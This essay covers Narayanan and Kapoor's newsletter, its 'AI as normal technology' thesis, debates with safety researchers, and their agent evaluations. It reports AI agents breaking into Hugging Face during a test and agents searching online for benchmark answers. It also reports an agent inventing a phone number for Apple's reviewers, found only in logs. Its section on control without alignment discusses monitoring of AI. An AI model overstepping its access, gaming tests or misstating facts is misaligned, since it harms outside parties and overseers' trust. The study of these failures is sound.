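# AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil): the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

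## What is the newsletter, and why did it change its name?

AI as Normal Technology is a newsletter about artificial intelligence by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan is a professor and directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor worked on AI at Facebook before joining the same centre as a doctoral student. They called the newsletter AI Snake Oil from 2022 until September 2025. They report over 60,000 readers on their own page, while the latest figure, from Sidestack's *AI as Normal Technology* entry as of June 2026, is more than 78,000 free subscribers. The current name refers to their thesis that people should understand and govern AI as they have earlier general-purpose technologies (those that most of the economy comes to use), such as electricity.

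People often use four terms when they argue about the newsletter. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

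### The original target

In November 2019 Narayanan put a set of lecture slides online, expecting the usual handful of readers. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times. The slides expressed a suspicion many people already had, that much of what companies sell as AI does not work. Within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, but he did not feel ready to write a book, according to the newsletter's first post, *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. In autumn 2020 Kapoor took a course that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matt Salganik on whether enough data makes everything predictable. In almost every case they examined, from children's results at school to geopolitical events, forecasters ran into strong limits, and the choice of method made little difference.

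The one exception was a series of papers reporting that AI far outperformed older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed this advantage. Once they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than 20-year-old ones.

The newsletter began as a companion to the book that grew out of this work. Kapoor told VentureBeat in 2023 that the newsletter had started the previous August. Princeton University Press published the book, *AI Snake Oil*, on 24 September 2024. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* defines AI snake oil as AI applications that "do not (and perhaps cannot) work". The book and newsletter overlap very little, because Narayanan and Kapoor kept lasting background for the book and used the newsletter to comment on new developments.

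The book's main distinction is between predictive and generative AI. In *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use "predictive AI" to mean AI that forecasts a person's future behaviour or outcomes so that an institution can make a decision about that person now, for instance on bail, a job or medical care. Generative AI produces text, images and the like. An early post, *A sneak peek into the book*, compared a generative tool, DALL-E 2, which could draw an astronaut riding a horse from a one-line description, with a predictive one, COMPAS, which forecasts which defendants will offend if a court frees them to await trial. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to offend at twice the rate of white defendants. Narayanan and Kapoor were broadly negative about predictive AI but broadly positive about generative AI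 in the long run, and thought it useful to essentially every knowledge worker.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limit on prediction to human behaviour itself rather than to the software, so they think a better model would not remove it. They infer this from repeated failures, in which many people tried many methods and kept meeting the same few obstacles. This is good evidence but not proof, and it applies much more strongly to crime or careers than to matters that follow more regular laws.

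Some of the failures in the early posts had cruder causes. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (November 2022) discusses a tool that Toronto officials used to decide when the city's beaches were safe for swimming. The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) identified the vendor as Cann Forecast, a Montreal startup whose forecasts replaced day-old laboratory tests. The developer claimed over 90% accuracy, yet the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Both can be true, because if the water is unsafe one day in ten, a tool that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time and misses every dangerous day. Officials never checked the tool's performance over the summer, and when reporters pressed them, they replied that a human always made the final decision. Narayanan and Kapoor call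 this a bait and switch because vendors sell full automation, then point to human oversight once something goes wrong. The tool predicted bacteria levels, so its failure is little evidence about the limits of predicting human lives. In July 2023 Global News reported that the city's beach data still came from predictive modelling.

### How a five-year cap disadvantaged young liver patients

The formula that has allocated most donor livers in Britain since 2018 is a stronger case, because careful people built it in public with good intentions. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues critiqued it in November 2024 in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

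When a liver becomes available, the algorithm takes 28 facts about the donor and each patient on the national list. It uses these to estimate how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without it. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The *Financial Times* found in 2023 that the algorithm disfavoured the young, even though they have more years to gain. A liver specialist told the paper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were.

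The cause is a cap. The algorithm counts survival only over the next five years:

Score = (expected years alive out of the next five, with the transplant) − (expected years alive out of the next five, without it)

About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term is roughly 4.5 years for almost everyone, and only the second term distinguishes patients. Suppose a hypothetical 30-year-old would live, on average, four of the next five years without a new liver, and a 60-year-old would live two. Their scores are 0.5 and 2.5, so the older patient gets the liver. The 30-year-old might have gained decades, but the score doesn't count any years beyond the fifth. In effect, the algorithm ranks patients by how soon they will die without a transplant, although its promoters had presented the modelling of survival *after* a transplant as the main reason to adopt it.

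The developers chose five years because they had five years of data. Narayanan and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, meaning that the quantity the model predicts (the target) differs from the quantity people care about (the construct). A patient group had pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the system went live. The model also predicted that patients with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, because the developers had fitted separate models to two different populations. For about three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A 2022 revision fixed the cancer problem but not the age problem.

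Narayanan and colleagues themselves report that follow-up studies found the new system saves more lives than the one it replaced. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that young patients wait 156 days longer than patients over 60, and included the health service's defence that the system saves lives. A reader of the newsletter objected that the old rule was a statistical formula too, and that calling standard survival regression "AI" is itself a kind of snake oil. The objection has merit, because the fault lies in the choice of outcome to predict, and a much simpler formula predicting the same outcome would share it.

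The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, made a broader version of this complaint about the book. He argued that human judges and doctors are also biased and inconsistent, so the question is whether the machine improves on them, and he thinks it usually does. Toronto's tool fails this comparison because it was less accurate than the daily water tests. The liver algorithm passes on total lives saved but treats one group badly, so "cannot work" would be too strong a description of it, and the essay does not use that phrase. Narayanan and colleagues suggested collecting better data, constraining the algorithm so that recipients' ages match what society thinks is fair, or dropping age as an input, which they liked least.

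### Two essays against hype

The newsletter also challenged claims that AI was more powerful, or more dangerous, than the evidence supported. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to overwhelm voters. In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined every case in a database that the magazine *WIRED* had compiled from elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project in which "cheap fakes", made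 with ordinary editing or none, outnumbered AI fakes in the US election by seven to one. They argued that people accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so a larger supply of fakes changes little.

The sample is limited because a database of known fakes leaves out any that nobody caught, but later counts point the same way. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international scientific panel that found just 215 instances across the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. It is less certain why deceptive deepfakes have been rare. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also found fewer of them than fact-checkers had expected, but attributed this to caution: influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. The study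 contrasts this explanation with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on cost and distribution, and it documents harmful uses other than deception. The difference matters for the future because people with no reputation to lose have no reason for that kind of caution.

The second essay has fared less well. In June 2024 the newsletter, still under its old name, published "AI scaling myths", with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." It argued against the belief that ever larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one definition is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that scaling laws describe only how much better a model predicts the next word as developers add size, data and computing power, and that no law predicts which new abilities will appear. They added that developers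 were already using all the readily available text, and that customers wanted cheaper models. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would produce AGI.

That essay made two predictions, which have fared differently. One was that commercial pressure would hold down model size. It expected models to grow by perhaps a couple more orders of magnitude, or not at all, while the computing power spent on training kept increasing. By December 2024, industry opinion had moved towards this view. Willison (2024), summarising a follow-up by Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a new dominant narrative in which model scaling was dead and had been replaced by "inference scaling", where a model uses more computation while working on an answer. Outsiders cannot check the prediction because the leading developers stopped publishing the size of their models.

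The other, more tentative prediction was that language models might plateau, as older kinds of model had. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards the view that language models cannot do much beyond what their training data contains. The models did not plateau, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, themselves describe rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". The claim about scaling *alone* still stands, because developers found other ways to improve the models. But anyone who read the essay in 2024 to learn whether AI would be far more capable two years later would have got the wrong idea. One passage that holds up better is where they wrote that AI might improve by practising on its own output in closed settings such as the game of Go, and perhaps in writing code. They expected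 such domains to be exceptions, though the exception has turned out to be a large one.

### From snake oil to normal technology

By the time the book came out, Narayanan and Kapoor no longer thought that talk of AI catastrophe was a distraction. In their October 2024 FAQ, they wrote that they had held that view when they belonged to the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Much of their work, they said, was now on AI safety. In April 2025 the Knight Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which offered an alternative to the view of AI as a potential superintelligence.

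The response to the essay surprised Narayanan and Kapoor. They renamed the newsletter in September 2025 and explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The essay had quickly become the most influential thing either had done, and they took that as a signal to write about the medium-term future instead of the faults of present products. They planned to expand the essay into a book, finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. They also admitted that the word "normal" had misled some readers into thinking they meant "nothing to see here". They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

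The new thesis also has a different basis from the scaling essay. Narayanan and Kapoor now predict slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly, because people and organisations take time to adopt a technology and change how they work to use it, a process called diffusion. They say that neither a laboratory breakthrough nor a disappointing product should change how sceptical anyone is of their view. This protects the thesis from the kind of evidence that overtook the earlier essay, but it also makes the thesis harder to test.

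Some of their old allies disliked the change. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objected that calling AI "normal" is, at least rhetorically, a very different kind of claim from calling it snake oil. This is clearly right about the titles, since only "snake oil" is an accusation against sellers. The objection would be weaker as a charge that Narayanan and Kapoor had reversed their views, because their book had already praised generative AI and used "snake oil" only for products that fail.

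### STABL

On 10 November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They co-founded it with Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford University researcher and, according to Bommasani's own page, lead author of the California report that led to the first US laws on frontier AI.

STABL has four founding theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits to society.
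- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Existing institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period, and they need serious reform.
- Society needs a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of them, and resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, must become central.

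The founders place themselves on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The top left is technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives here, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want above all to slow the growth of capabilities. The bottom right is for people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL places itself in the top right, the "missing quadrant" of the announcement's title, which it describes as sparsely populated but not empty.

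Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone at the bottom right replies that drug discovery was never the bottleneck, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply and ask what would make trials faster, such as computer simulation or reforming the regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own position is in the best corner of their chart, as tends to happen when people draw their own. The chart is a little unfair to the critics because it has no axis for the risk of an accident or attack that doesn't depend on slow institutions adopting AI. Someone who fears such an event can want to slow AI's development while still believing that hospitals and law firms will adopt it slowly.

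The announcement also pays more attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI) than Narayanan and Kapoor once did. In September 2025 they said they had barely discussed it because better technical design could not overcome bottlenecks outside the system, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if RSI arrived. The first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards RSI.

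## What does "AI as normal technology" claim, and how do safety researchers answer?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 to state a worldview and did not try to answer every counterargument. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

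### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument applies an older theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan set out these stages in slides for a World Bank conference, giving each its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
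|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models can do a task but not reliably; the last steps to a finished product are hard |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

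Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on how fast products can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

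Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Adaptation can take even longer. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

This chain supports the economic claim that better capabilities will not remove the barriers further along. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the safety claim that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that the arguments for these claims barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight Institute, they acknowledge that many people find their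 framework useful for economics but are not convinced about safety.

### The example of software engineering

Software is a demanding test of the economic claim because AI is at its most capable there, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which a team decides what to build, writes the code, then checks the result and answers for it. AI has shrunk the coding step, but that step was often a small part of the job. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding.

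The best evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to help establish when each developer adopted an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own was 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), 50% more projects, and only 30% more releases of finished software.

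Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version for a single stage, with equal weights on the two inputs, shows what that implies:

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

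Here A is the work that arrives from the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort, and the exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises output by only 26% from the same starting point, because people still have to handle the work that arrives.

The bottleneck is real, but the study does not settle whether it will last. Demirer and colleagues write that this depends partly on future models, which might produce code that needs less review or take over later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more confident that it will last, saying that the outer layers of the sandwich resist automation for reasons other than capability. Yet releases did increase with successive tools. Autocomplete raised them by 10%, and agents that work alongside the programmer added about 20%.

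Their case for permanence has a weak point in each of the outer layers, deciding and delivering. For deciding, they argue that once AI can make a decision, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage over competitors, so human judgement moves up to harder decisions. This only works if there is always some harder decision that humans make better. For delivering, they argue that society can choose to keep humans accountable through law and shared norms, even if the technical barriers disappear. That may be good policy, but it is a recommendation, not evidence about what companies will do.

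The record on jobs supports them better. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, and its layoffs covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies may under-report. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that AI had slowed the growth of US coders' employment by about three percentage points a year, which is substantial, but that employment was still growing.

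### Who adopts AI first?

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander wrote on behalf of the AI Futures Project. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027 with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. That scenario, published in the same month as the essay, describes self-improving AI that reaches superintelligence within a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor supported their claim of slow diffusion with a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Alexander objects that the review covers only the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical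 decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends on how much people use AI and what they use it for, not on access alone. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

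The 76% and 12% figures are hard to reconcile, probably because the surveys asked about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the number of people who have tried a tool is weak evidence of how their work has changed. But their answer doesn't address Alexander's main argument, which is about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of the essay. AI companies don't need to persuade anyone like a hospital board, and they already use their own latest models.

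### Recursive self-improvement

Alexander sees this as the main disagreement. He expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would make any current list of things AI can't do irrelevant. He thinks the resulting systems could even help remove the outside barriers, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

In the April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander replies that his model has no sudden jump either, but that a smooth exponential curve can still rise too fast for anyone to keep up.

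He also disputes that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show that AI progress has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours of practice. The cars took longer because AI needs far more data than a person does, and he sees no reason why that should remain true. A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles raised a good objection in the comments. Learners steer correctly into a corner by turning the handlebars the "wrong" way, without being taught to or knowing that they do it. They may be reusing abilities that evolved over a very long time, in which case ten hours understates what went into the skill. This weakens the comparison with teenagers, though it doesn't show that AI must stay slow.

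Narayanan and Kapoor's reply about bottlenecks outside the AI system is strong for medicine, where new knowledge depends on real-world experiments such as drug trials. It is weaker for AI research, where many experiments run on computers an AI company already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor have since begun to test how much of that research AI can do.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The essay contains one prediction that people could check fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform humans, as it has in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the human forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and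 that trained people are already close to the best possible score.

Alexander accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but asks why the limit should lie exactly where humans are now. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", who did better than anyone previously known. Better ways of combining many people's forecasts followed. Alexander suggests that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the limit might turn out to be near the present level.

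The guide replies that he has mistaken the claim for one about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor count tools and training as part of human ability, so it rises as these improve. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from vast amounts of computation, so a well-trained team with simple tools can forecast nearly as well as possible.

This makes the claim clearer but also harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI may improve the human side too. If the human team can use the best AI forecaster, AI can outperform the team only when the people add nothing to it. The claim is better judged by its original wording, which refers to "simple automated tools".

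*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. Whether that is right depends on what counts as disproving them. A program that beats the average forecaster may still lose to a trained team. Evidence that chatbots are strongly persuasive would make the prediction about persuasion less plausible, but changing people's opinions is not the same as getting them to act against their own interests.

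### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model often has no information about what its output is for. A request for a polite business email looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against phishing, and spam filters, browser protections and staff training are better defences. To guard against accidents, they recommend auditing systems before release, monitoring them afterwards, and following the standard computer security rule of giving each program only the access it needs. They say that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

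Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that it will work against something much more capable. He compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords can protect an ordinary company from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency faces opponents with the resources of a state, so it also has to care whether its own staff are loyal. Spam filters work partly because nobody needs to worry that the filter is helping the spammer.

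The comparison is fair if superintelligence is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Here the disagreement about safety depends on the disagreement about capability. They also argue that a system which takes commands too literally would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Alexander's counterexample is an existing chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update whose instructions told it to avoid political correctness. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

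In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, regards the break-in as a refutation of the whole thesis. That is too strong for the economic claim, because the break-in has little bearing on how fast companies adopt AI. But it is a serious problem for the guide's statement that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because the harm reached an outside company before any customer was involved. A defender of the thesis could answer that isolating a test properly is ordinary engineering, and that one failure does not show it is impossible. But OpenAI is one of the companies best equipped to prevent such a failure, so it is difficult to keep calling control easy.

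### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

The signatories use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Kokotajlo and the other AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that, for at least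 50 years, there would still be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI.

More surprisingly, all five agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They want developers to be open about safety measures and governments to watch for any secret attempt at rapid self-improvement. They still disagree about whether control can substitute for alignment once AI is better than people at most things.

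### Could anything refute the thesis?

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is "almost tautological" in many readers' minds, and that anyone who accepts their account of the causal chain already agrees with the thesis. Hardly anyone denies that an invention must reach users through products before it changes an economy. A reader of the newsletter asked what would count against the thesis if it is compatible with both fast and slow diffusion, and with both large and small harms.

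*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises a related objection to the word "normal". In an interview, Narayanan had described a future in which chief executives might hand most big decisions to AI. If such AI still counts as normal, it is unclear what the word excludes.

The charge applies to the guide's restatement but not to everything in the April essay. The essay's timescale of decades could turn out to be wrong, and so could its predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The practical advice depends on these commitments, because the fact that inventions need users is not enough to show that it is safe to worry less about the speed of AI development.

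Audrey Watters makes the opposite objection, that "normal" concedes too much to AI. Calling AI normal does imply that it will spread and that the remaining task is to manage it. Someone who wants schools to refuse AI would dispute that.

The scope of the thesis has also changed, with an exception moving from a footnote into the main claim. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the thesis held even given "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", with a qualification only in a footnote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause.

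Narayanan still disagreed with Alexander. He said that he was not very worried about self-improvement, and that nothing a company might achieve in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the newer wording, which acknowledges more openly what could go wrong, also narrows the thesis. Self-improvement is the main point in dispute with Alexander, and a framework that applies only until self-improvement causes a discontinuity gives no reason to think that it won't cause one.

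## Why do the authors distrust benchmarks, and what do their own tests show?

Arguments about self-improving AI rely heavily on test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor have long doubted that those scores measure what people think they measure, and one of their early examples was the professional exam. Passing the bar exam shows that a language model can answer bar exam questions, but lawyers spend most of their time on other things, such as finding out what a client wants. The exam works reasonably well for people because someone who can pass it usually has the other abilities the job needs, or can learn them. That may not be true of a model trained on more legal text than any lawyer could read.

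The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that many tests of knowledge consist of multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask a model in practice. A model that always guesses will score better on a multiple-choice medical test than one that admits uncertainty, even though it is worse for a doctor to rely on.

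Benchmarks can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to score, developers can also train a model on it, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. But an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) can also fail because a website requires proof that its visitor is human, and that failure is little evidence about the ability being tested.

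### Cost and reliability

In July 2024, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) criticized developers for reporting accuracy and ignoring cost, which made agents needlessly complex and expensive. It also reported that many benchmarks held back too few unseen tasks, or none, so agents could score well through shortcuts that worked nowhere else. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reported on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. The logs showed that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

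The work on reliability, first released in February 2026, goes further. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Does the system behave the same way each time? Does it cope with faults and rewordings? Does it know when it is likely to fail? How bad are its failures? They answer these with twelve measures, of which outcome consistency is the easiest to follow. They ran each task five times and scored it as:

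Consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, despite large gains in accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Many models still had trouble when someone reworded a request. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence better matched their average success rate, but they were not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

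Some of the apparent stagnation in consistency could come from models starting to solve tasks that used to be beyond them. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five has become more capable, yet its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This doesn't explain the sensitivity to rewording, and inconsistency still matters in practice. A programmer who checks every suggestion can put up with an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised probably can't.

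### Testing agents in the open

In April 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and 15 collaborators launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, messy task, usually in the real world. People may step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and researchers read the logs instead of relying on a single score. They want to find out what agents can do at their best, as an early warning of what may soon be common.

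For the first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help only once, when it lost track of some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the researchers discovered only from the logs. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

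The agent succeeded, and Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple to expect a flood of such apps. The result shows that their methods don't always produce the answer a sceptic would like. But a single run can't rank models or show how often an agent would succeed.

### The shadow evaluation

CRUX next examined whether agents can do AI research, the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement. In most earlier tests, agents tried to improve a known number, such as the speed of a training run. Other tests relied on anonymous conference review of AI-written papers, but conference reviewers are overworked and inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

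*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a third method, the shadow evaluation. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote that paper grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments on rented chips.

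The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's own collaborators, nine of 11 of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The research was much worse. David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, gave the other paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. Both thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

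- **Poor judgement about what is worth publishing.** The agents tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- **Failure to back out of dead ends.** The agent looking for a detector rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".
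- **Poor sense of time and money.** Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
- **Drift from instructions.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers broke the conference's page limit.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Most of the failures recurred. This agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with, but it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

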